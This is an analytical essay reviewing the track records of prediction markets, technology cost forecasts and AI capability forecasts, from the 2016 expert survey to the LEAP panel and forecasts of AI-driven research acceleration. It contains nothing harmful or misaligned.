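Prediction platforms have resolved far more questions than any tournament. On some, people bet real money on events, and the price of a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens can be read as a probability, so 70 cents means 70%. On others, they bet play money or enter forecasts. *The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, 2026), whose final version appeared in PNAS, collected about a million resolved contracts and questions from four platforms, covering twelve domains and horizons from hours to years. Events that the platforms gave a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the abstract quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026).

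*Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news report from NEWSru.co.il, says that the forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, when much of the relevant information hadn't yet come out. They then became more accurate, mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen and which wouldn't. The platforms consistently overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and consistently underestimated the chances of events involving elections.

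A million forecasts can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on a particular kind of question. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 292 million trades on two of the same platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, the subject, the time left, the combination of the two, and the size of the trade together explained 87% of the variation in calibration. Forecasters' knowledge of the subject may matter too. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, found that markets on epidemics did worse than simple statistical forecasts, and note that the people who bet in them usually have no training in epidemiology.

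A platform can be well calibrated and still be of little use, like the forecaster who says "30%" every morning. For that reason, the economics writer Nicholas Decker (2026) compared Brier scores instead in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* Prediction markets consistently beat every other source he compared them with except sports betting markets. On geopolitics, they beat a Uppsala University forecast of combat deaths. So the platforms' forecasts are informative as well as calibrated, at least on the questions Decker tested.

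This is good evidence for asking a crowd about events in the next year or two. It provides much less evidence about longer forecasts, because a collection that covers only ten years can't contain many questions that took ten years to resolve. It also doesn't identify good individual forecasters, since a price combines the views of everyone who trades.

### Old forecasts of new technology

Technologists have published long-range forecasts for decades. Luke Muehlhauser studied this record in 2019 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes many bets on long-term outcomes. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* concludes that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasts of ten years or more.

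Many past forecasts are too vague to score. If someone predicted in 1970 that robots would be "widely used" in homes by 2000, a scorer would first have to decide what "widely" meant. Even when a forecast is precise, the data to check it may not exist. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so it's hard to test their calibration, and it's often unclear whether they had any reason to care about being right.

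Forecasting records also usually lack a baseline for how hard the predictions were, and a success rate means very little without one. Suppose a forecaster made 50 predictions for the year 2000 and 40 came true. That 80% success rate would be impressive if most informed people at the time had expected 20 of the predicted events, but not if everyone had expected 45.

In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine attributes of technology forecasts, including subject, source, method and time horizon, affected their accuracy. Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts with shorter time horizons were more accurate than those with longer ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones.

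The result depends on what counts as correct. If a 1980 forecast said a device would arrive by 1990 and it arrived in 1998, the forecast was right about the device but wrong about the date. Fye and colleagues looked at both. Expert forecasts had the highest share of events that eventually happened, while quantitative forecasts were best at getting the date right. The experts seem to have had a good sense of what was possible but less idea of when it would happen, which limits how much their record supports relying on experts for AI timelines.

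Fye and colleagues also found that events were about as likely to come earlier than predicted as later, contrary to the stereotype that new technologies always arrive later than forecast.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found more encouraging results over a longer period. They assessed forecasts that several writers made in the 1990s about military technology by 2020, and judged them quite accurate overall by several measures. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than forecasts about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles.

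Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't tell why from their data. This may be because computing power became cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades, so anyone who extended the trend would have known roughly what the machines of 2020 could do. If so, the good record in computing would be a poor guide to a period when the trend changes.

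### Experts against trend lines

Energy costs are the closest comparison to AI progress that has a proper forecasting record. Experts gave probabilities or ranges for how fast a technology would improve, and someone later measured how fast it did. Two simple formulas can also compete with the experts.

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that aeroplanes became cheaper to build as factories made more of them. Wright's law says that each doubling of cumulative production (everything made so far) cuts the cost by the same percentage, known as the learning rate. In symbols, the cost when cumulative production reaches Q is

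C = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

where C₀ and Q₀ are today's cost and cumulative production, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). Moore's law, in its general form, leaves out production and says that cost falls by the same percentage every year:

C = C₀ × (1 − d)^t

where d is the annual percentage fall and t is the number of years. (The original version, by the chip maker Gordon Moore, was about the number of components on a chip.)

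A hypothetical battery costs $100. Its cumulative production has doubled every two years, and its cost has fallen by 20% with each doubling. Someone using Wright's law would project a further 20% fall per doubling, while someone using Moore's law would project the equivalent annual fall of 10.6%. Their forecasts for ten years' time will agree only if cumulative production doubles five times by then.

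| Production over the next ten years | Doublings | Wright's law | Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as before | 5 | $33 | $33 |
| Grows twice as fast | 10 | $11 | $33 |
| Slows sharply | 2 | $64 | $33 |

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecasts if production keeps growing at the same rate as before. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such formulas on 62 technologies, fitting each formula to the data available at a past date and comparing its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind because production of most technologies had grown at a roughly constant rate.

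A practical problem with Wright's law is that a forecaster in 2026 has to guess future production, whereas a test on past data can use the true figures. Cause and effect may also run both ways, because a cheaper battery sells better.

A trend line needs a range around it as much as an expert's forecast does. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, treated Moore's law as a steady fall with random ups and downs, and used data on 53 technologies to work out how large the errors should be. In a simplified version of their model, each year's change in the logarithm of cost has a standard deviation of σ, and the forecaster has m years of past data. The variance of the error after τ years is then

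σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future random changes. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the average rate, an error that repeats every year. If σ is 0.1 and m is 20 for the battery, the variance after ten years is 0.01 × (10 + 100/20) = 0.15, so the 90% range runs from about $17 to $62 around the forecast of $33. After twenty years, the range extends a factor of 2.8 above and below the forecast. In Farmer and Lafond's full model, a good year also makes the next year more likely to be good, which widens the range further. When they tested the model on past data, the errors were about as large as it predicted.

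A trend line can therefore come with a realistic range without any input from experts. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested whether experts would have done better. For six energy technologies with older expert elicitations, they used Wright's and Moore's laws to produce forecasts from various past years, then compared both kinds of forecast with the costs in 2019. The trend-based ranges contained the true cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it.

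Both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, where new policies and social and market forces sped up progress. When they made new forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. This is worrying because the experts' earlier ranges had missed more often than the models'. The classical model penalizes this kind of overconfidence most heavily.

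This doesn't prove that trend lines beat experts in general. The researchers chose the two laws after solar panels and wind turbines had been getting cheaper for decades, and long cost records tend to survive for technologies that succeeded. Laura Díaz Anadón, who co-wrote the study, also warns in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that it covered one period and a group of related technologies. If a single surge in climate policy made all six cheaper, the six misses in the same direction are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

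Not every mathematical model forecasts technology well. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* argues that the large energy-economy models used for climate policy have consistently underestimated how fast renewables would spread and overestimated their costs. The formulas that forecast well were simple and relied on the technology's own past data.

### Why did the experts miss?

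A team led by Ryan Wiser at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveyed wind power experts in 2015 and again in 2020. Costs fell much faster between the surveys than the first group had predicted. After this miss, experts in the second survey expected costs in 2050 to be about half of what the 2015 survey had predicted, Wiser and colleagues (2021) report in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*.

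Most of this large change in the experts' forecast came from the new starting point. In 2015 they expected costs to fall by 35% to 41% by 2050. In 2020 they expected a fall of 37% to 49% from a level that was already much lower. At the middle of each range, the expected 2050 cost went from 62% of the starting cost to 57%. That change alone would have lowered the forecast by about 8%, and the rest of the drop came from the fall in costs that had already happened. The experts accepted the lower cost after a period of unusually fast progress, but they expected the fast progress to end.

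The cautious experts may turn out to be right. Gambhir (2021) lists material shortages and physical limits on performance among the reasons that learning curves may flatten, and adds that learning rates may differ at different stages of a technology's maturity. Solar prices did rise in early 2021, when polysilicon became expensive. But experts may also be cautious because they fear ridicule. Gambhir told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that fast. A 2025 review of cost data, *Clean technology cost projections*, notes that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

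One way round this problem is to ask experts about features of a technology that they can already observe. Sievert and colleagues asked them to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much each one had to be adapted to its site. A solar panel is simple and the same everywhere, so it tends to get cheaper quickly, whereas a nuclear plant is complex and usually needs a design for its own site. The researchers then matched the ratings to the learning rates of similar technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the resulting cost ranges overlapped by 83% to 100% with actual costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. This result is promising, but wide ranges overlap easily and three technologies are too few to prove the method.

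A cost forecast can be wrong even when its learning rate is right. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, finds that the same rate can give very different costs, depending on whether experience with one design also lowers the cost of others. For example, two designs might each cost $100, with one million of each made so far and a learning rate of 20%. Manufacturers then make another two million of design A and none of B. If lessons from one design help with the other, cost depends on total production, which has doubled from two to four million, so both designs should cost $80. If they don't, cost depends on each design's own production. A has gone from one to three million and should cost $70, while B stays at $100. Past data may fit both assumptions about equally well, especially if production of the two designs has always grown together.

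### When the rate of progress changes

The records differ on whether forecasters tend to expect too much or too little of technology. Prediction platforms overestimated the chances of technology events, but energy experts underestimated how fast costs would fall. Forecasts in Fye and colleagues' collection erred about equally in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that participants expected too much of some climate technologies. One way to reconcile these results is that platform questions are often about whether something new will happen by a deadline, and many plans slip, while costs can keep falling without any single event. Still, the records give no basis for correcting an AI forecast by a standard amount on the assumption that people are always too pessimistic about technology.

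Of these records, only the Good Judgment Project's shows that the same people forecast better than others from year to year, and nearly all its questions were about the following year. The long-range technology records mostly compare methods and don't help with choosing between individual forecasters. They suggest that someone forecasting an AI cost or test score five years out should start from the trend and widen the range that experts give.

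The most relevant cases for takeoff speed are the very few in which the rate of progress changed. Most of the 62 technologies in Nagy and colleagues' data improved at a fairly constant rate. Farmer and Lafond's formula allows for error in estimating that rate, but not for a rate that doubles halfway through the forecast period. Energy costs in the 2010s are the closest to a real test, because several technologies began improving faster at the same time. Experts and trend lines both underestimated that progress.

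The battery example shows why a steady period can't fill this gap. If production grows as before, Wright's law and Moore's law make the same forecast every year and earn the same score, so that record gives no reason to choose one over the other. If production then starts to grow twice as fast and Wright's law is correct, the battery will cost $11 after ten years, while Moore's law would still predict $33.

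## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Researchers have scored AI forecasts made from 2016 to spring 2026. AI progress sped up around 2024, so these records, unlike most of the cost data, include a change in the rate of progress.

### The early record

In a 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how many years it would be until each of 32 tasks had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible for AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a paper on the survey, pointed out that many of the expected dates were within a decade and would later provide evidence of how reliable individual experts were.

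Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the researchers' answers in early 2023. The median answers implied that AI would have managed about nine of the tasks by then, and Levermore counted ten. The Brier score was 0.19 (lower is better). Someone who knew that the total would be ten, but not which ten, could have given every task a 31% chance and scored 0.21, so the researchers did slightly better without knowing the total. If they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or AI to progress 1.5 times as fast, their score would have worsened to about 0.27.

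The total was close partly because errors cancelled out. AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at robotics and playing games.

Levermore's count involves a good deal of judgement. The survey defined a task as feasible when a leading lab could manage it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't easily check this, and Levermore's 90% range for the number of feasible tasks was 7 to 15. The answers also depended on the form of the question. Researchers asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty hit gave a median of ten years, but those asked for the chance of this within ten years gave a median of 27.5%. Levermore scored only the median answers, so the analysis can't show which researchers were reliable.

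Metaculus, a forecasting platform with thousands of users, scored its own AI forecasts at around the same time. On 64 yes/no questions, the plain median of recent forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207. A second forecast gave more weight to users with better records, then made the result more extreme, and scored 0.182. So something like performance weighting seems to have helped on these questions.

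On the 88 questions about quantities and dates, the weighted forecast did slightly worse than the plain median, with a score of 0.103 against 0.096. Metaculus scored these by treating each as a long series of yes/no questions ("Will the value be below 10? Below 11?") and averaging the Brier scores. Metaculus's researchers noted that the crowd had been overconfident on the questions where it did worst, and making an overconfident forecast more extreme adds to the error. Both forecasts still did much better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers, which scored 0.172.

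Many of these questions were about funding, laws or export bans, so the scores only partly reflect skill at forecasting what AI systems can do.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022 to forecast threats to humanity and nearer-term events that might be relevant to them. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Three of these were about scores on standard language model tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

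The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports how likely each group had thought these outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Multiplying each group's probabilities for the four outcomes gives a combined chance of one in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about one in 500 for the experts. This calculation assumes the outcomes were independent, which they weren't. A general improvement in language models would raise all four results, so a forecaster who missed that one development would underestimate all of them.

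Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

In all six cases, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters, and they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Perhaps AI experts knew something about AI that the superforecasters didn't, or perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field and the optimists happened to be right about AI. The tournament has too few resolved questions to tell.

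Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be luck. Weighting superforecasters and experts by their overall scores would therefore have given them about the same weight on AI, although the experts had put two and a half times as much probability on the AI outcomes that occurred.

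The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so combining forecasts mattered far more than choosing between the groups. The median was still no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend, and typical individuals were also less accurate than a formula that predicted no change. These formulas had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so their overall success doesn't show that they would have predicted the AI test scores.

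### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, ran a survey asking 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter. About three-quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, though usually for no more than five years. The group had unusually short timelines, with half expecting machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The research group Epoch AI published the results.

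| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
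| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, especially since several scores had to double or more. But the near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, whose FrontierMath score was about ten times the previous record. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median made afterward was about 10% too high. The combined median fell between them and was almost exactly right.

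Of all the tests, forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, where they predicted too low a score. Some thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that wins hacking contests might attract unwelcome attention. Others argued that the test was hard but didn't extrapolate from past scores. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters predicted too high a score. They reasoned that companies were training their models for this kind of task and that scores tend to climb quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was puzzled that the score hadn't come closer to 90%.

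Revenue was a much bigger surprise, growing 4.8-fold in a year from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but even from the correct one, the doubling or tripling that many forecasters assumed would have given at most $19.2 billion.

Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for the cybersecurity rating, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many forecasters had not expected AI to give meaningful help to non-experts trying to make such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for the medians is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much.

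Epoch AI suggests that the forecasts of real-world effects were worse partly because good data to extrapolate was scarcer. Someone forecasting a test score could start from a chart of previous scores, but there was no similar chart for how much a chatbot helps an amateur biologist.

About four in ten participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the seven measures, 77% of the ranges contained it. The share was lowest for revenue, at 58%. These participants were far better calibrated than most of the specialists on Cooke's panels, at least on questions about a single year.

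People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher test scores than the others did, but they were no more accurate.

### Grading a scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. It contained many precise predictions, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the ones about 2025 with what happened.

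They expressed most of the results as a pace. A pace of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. As a rough example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. Its valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025 in the scenario, but actually did so in October. The company took about six months to make a gain that took two months in the scenario, a pace of about a third.

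Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at roughly 65%, grouping the predictions into categories before aggregating them. The mean of the individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but they considered those figures less informative.

By July 2026 their preliminary estimate had risen to about 75%, and in August the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were combined. Part of the increase may come from dropping some older predictions, including those for test scores in mid-2025, because removing predictions that missed raises the average even if AI progress stays the same. In one of the dropped predictions, the top SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%.

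Some of the outcomes used to judge the forecasts are themselves estimates. A company's valuation is public, but nobody knows exactly how much AI speeds up software research inside OpenAI. The project's estimate of this speedup was well behind the scenario, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of the initial speedup. For METR's measure of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the result depended on which forecast was used. AI was improving at 1.04 times the pace of one trajectory from the project's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the team's published curve, which contained an error.

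Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Chinese models were about four months behind American ones in mid-2026, close to the scenario's six months. In the scenario, the Chinese government had also merged the country's AI projects by then, but there was no sign of this in reality. The team calls its forecast of rising public concern about AI its biggest predictive error, because the survey it had chosen to measure concern showed no increase.

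Unlike a forecast with probabilities, a scenario describes one path, which its writers may consider the most likely while expecting events to take longer on average. Lifland's median date for an AI that could outperform the best human coders was 2030, about three years later than in the scenario. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace is therefore slower than the scenario predicted, but not necessarily slower than Lifland expected. The scenario's writers also did the grading, although they published their predictions in advance and their workings afterwards.

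### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which produced the AGI forecasts of spring 2026, is the most systematic attempt so far to build track records for AI experts. Murphy and colleagues describe its design. By late 2025, 339 experts had taken part, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

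Each month the panellists get five or six questions with detailed rules for deciding the answer. For quantities they give a median and 25th and 75th percentiles, and they explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn $2,000 a year for taking part in every survey, plus prizes for accuracy. The Institute plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat some questions, so it can see how the same people change their minds.

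People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who answered. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the responses to correct for these imbalances, and the main results barely changed. Reweighting can't correct for any difference in views between the lab employees who answered and those who declined.

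The wording of questions has also made some forecasts hard to interpret. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the question asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert should answer 23% if they are certain that 23% of the panel will choose it, but also if they see a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. The answers therefore can't show how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

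Questions about test scores are clearer, and on these AI soon caught up with the panel's forecasts.

| Measure | Date of survey | Level at the time | Median expert forecast | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 19% | 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Nov–Dec 2025 | About 7% | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
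| Software tasks AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | Apr–May 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast was the worst of these. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and AI passed that level more than four years early. Epoch AI, which runs the test, revised it in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026), so the 2026 scores are not strictly comparable with the 19% that the experts saw. But the score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

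The coding result in the table is less dramatic than it looks. The test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. When the Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five, which is a big jump for a single model but only two more than earlier models had solved together. The forecast was still much too low, since the experts had expected a score of 33% to take five years.

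METR's figure had not quite reached the forecast for the end of 2026, but most of the forecast rise had happened before the survey closed. Panellists also forecast when AI would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If task length kept doubling every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, it would rise from 1.5 hours to eight in about 17 months, in September 2027. The median expert therefore expected a marked slowdown.

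By then the superforecasters expected faster progress on this question than the experts did, the reverse of 2022. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters who answered both surveys also raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, while experts raised theirs by 0.20.

### A famous problem in mathematics

A survey in December 2024 asked more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

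A researcher whose median date was 2054 could still have given a 5% chance to 2026 or earlier. But missing by 28 years on a 30-year forecast is a very large error, and these forecasters worked on AI.

LEAP's experts had more recent evidence when they answered a similar question in August and September 2025. In *Wave 2* (2025), their median probabilities of AI solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to, were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Those who gave low numbers stressed that mathematicians had solved only one of the problems in 25 years, and that contest problems can be solved with known techniques while these would need new ideas. Those who gave high numbers often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one within a year or a year and a half. OpenAI published a solution to one about 20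 months after his statement.

Many of the panellists also had a purely procedural reason for caution. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, and the Institute waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he could put the chance for 2027 at 2% because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median forecast of either experts or superforecasters.

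Under this rule, low forecasts will score well whatever the reasoning behind them. Since the solution came out in September 2026, the Clay Institute can't recognize it before September 2028, so the correct answer for 2027 will be "no". A panellist who said 2% because AI would never be creative enough will get the same score as Mayland, who had read the rules. Todd calls his 7% for the end of 2027 "woefully off", but if that was his answer to LEAP's question, it will score well too.

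### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

Todd compared how well several groups had forecast AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

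He collected these forecasts from several sources, which aren't a representative sample. He began with an article he had written in March 2025, describing what AI could do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. He then added his own forecasts as a LEAP panellist, the group medians on the same LEAP questions, the AI Futures Project's scenario, the researchers' survey and public statements by company leaders. The comparison between experts, superforecasters and the public is fairly solid because they answered identical questions. Company leaders chose what to predict and rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can score them in the same way.

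Todd's verdict on them depends on which statements one picks. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk, who wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. At the end of 2025, the best AI still failed more than a quarter of OSWorld's simple computer tasks. But Hassabis's statement about the Millennium problem was off by only a few months.

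Todd judged that about three of the trends in his own article were on track and three or four were too slow. Of his five forecasts on LEAP, the results of three fell within his ranges, and the other two forecasts were much too low. One of those two was a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which AI passed a year early. He may have overestimated revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion a year for leading AI companies by the end of 2026. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together by then, and the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

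He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. This was easy to get right, since predicting no change was enough, but it shows that people can underestimate AI's test scores without underestimating everything else about it.

### Did the errors have the same cause?

Todd attributes many of the slow forecasts, including his own, to AI progress switching to a faster trend in 2024. In early 2025 nobody could be sure that the new trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two.

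A forecast between two trends is reasonable, but it will be wrong if either trend continues. Suppose a measure of AI ability used to double every year and has recently started doubling every six months. Over two years, it would grow fourfold on the old trend and 16-fold on the new one. A forecaster who can't tell which will hold might predict eightfold growth, which would be wrong by a factor of two either way. If thousands of forecasters reason like this and the new trend continues, they will all underestimate progress on every measure that follows it.

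Percentage scores make the error worse. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a test can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Progress is easier to compare using the odds of solving a problem, meaning the share solved divided by the share not solved. LEAP's FrontierMath forecast, from 19% in summer 2025 to 75% at the end of 2030, implies that the odds double about every 18 months. The score actually rose to 94% by September 2026, which implies a doubling time of less than two and a half months. Part of that gap may come from the corrected problems, but a forecaster looking only at percentage points would have had little idea how quickly a score can climb through the middle of the range.

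The faster trend can't explain all of the misses, though. Levermore had already found in early 2023 that AI was ahead of the researchers' expectations at writing text and code, and participants in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts well before 2024. The revenue forecasts missed for a partly separate reason, since revenue depends on whether customers decide to pay for AI as well as on how well it does on tests.

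Some forecasts also overestimated progress during the new trend. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median of 15 forecasts at one point was about 66%, but the result was 40.7%. An analyst writing for Epoch AI had expected more than 50% and attributes part of the error to reading too much into o3's sudden jump. Within about a year, people had both overestimated and underestimated progress on FrontierMath. The high forecasts were for a few months ahead and followed a dramatic result, while LEAP's low forecasts were for several years ahead. The AI Digest participants and the AI Futures Project both overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and public concern about AI grew much less than either had expected.

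If one faster trend explains most of the recent misses, these records contain less evidence than the number of questions suggests. Someone who assumed in early 2025 that the new trend would continue would have beaten most LEAP panelists on FrontierMath, coding and task length, and would look like an exceptional forecaster in all three areas because of one correct guess.

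## What do experts and forecasters expect of AI speeding up its own development?

Forecasts of AI speeding up its own development are much rarer than forecasts of test scores. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study in which eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029.

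### A threefold acceleration

Progress counts as tripled if effective compute grows by at least as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Tripling the pace therefore means cubing the yearly growth factor. For example, if effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years (an invented figure), it grew a millionfold in total, and matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year.

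The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups doubted that growth in computing power would speed up much. They thought rapid acceleration was most likely in post-training, the further training and adjustment that developers do after a model's main training run.

These answers depend on timelines as well as takeoff speed. The latest two-year period the question covers is 2027 to 2028. Ana and Ben both expect AI systems to take over AI research in 2035, so both should give a low probability, even though Ana expects progress to accelerate sharply afterwards and Ben doesn't.

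Some of the pilot's other questions bear more directly on takeoff speed. Participants imagined that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. On that condition, the superforecasters' median probability of a tripling before 2029 rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. METR concludes that seeing such a result would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups.

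The experts' median hardly moved, which is odd. Someone who gave 20% without the condition and 20.5% with it would have to think a tripling nearly as likely if AI failed at month-long research projects, or already be almost sure that AI would succeed at them. But the median needn't match any one expert's views. With eight experts, it is the average of the two middle answers, so the other six could change a good deal without affecting it.

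Forecasts changed much more on the condition that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the pilot's experts thought a tripling more likely than not, though some of the superforecasters remained much more sceptical. A high score on RE-Bench, whose research tasks take about a day, made little difference because many participants already expected AI to reach that score by 2027.

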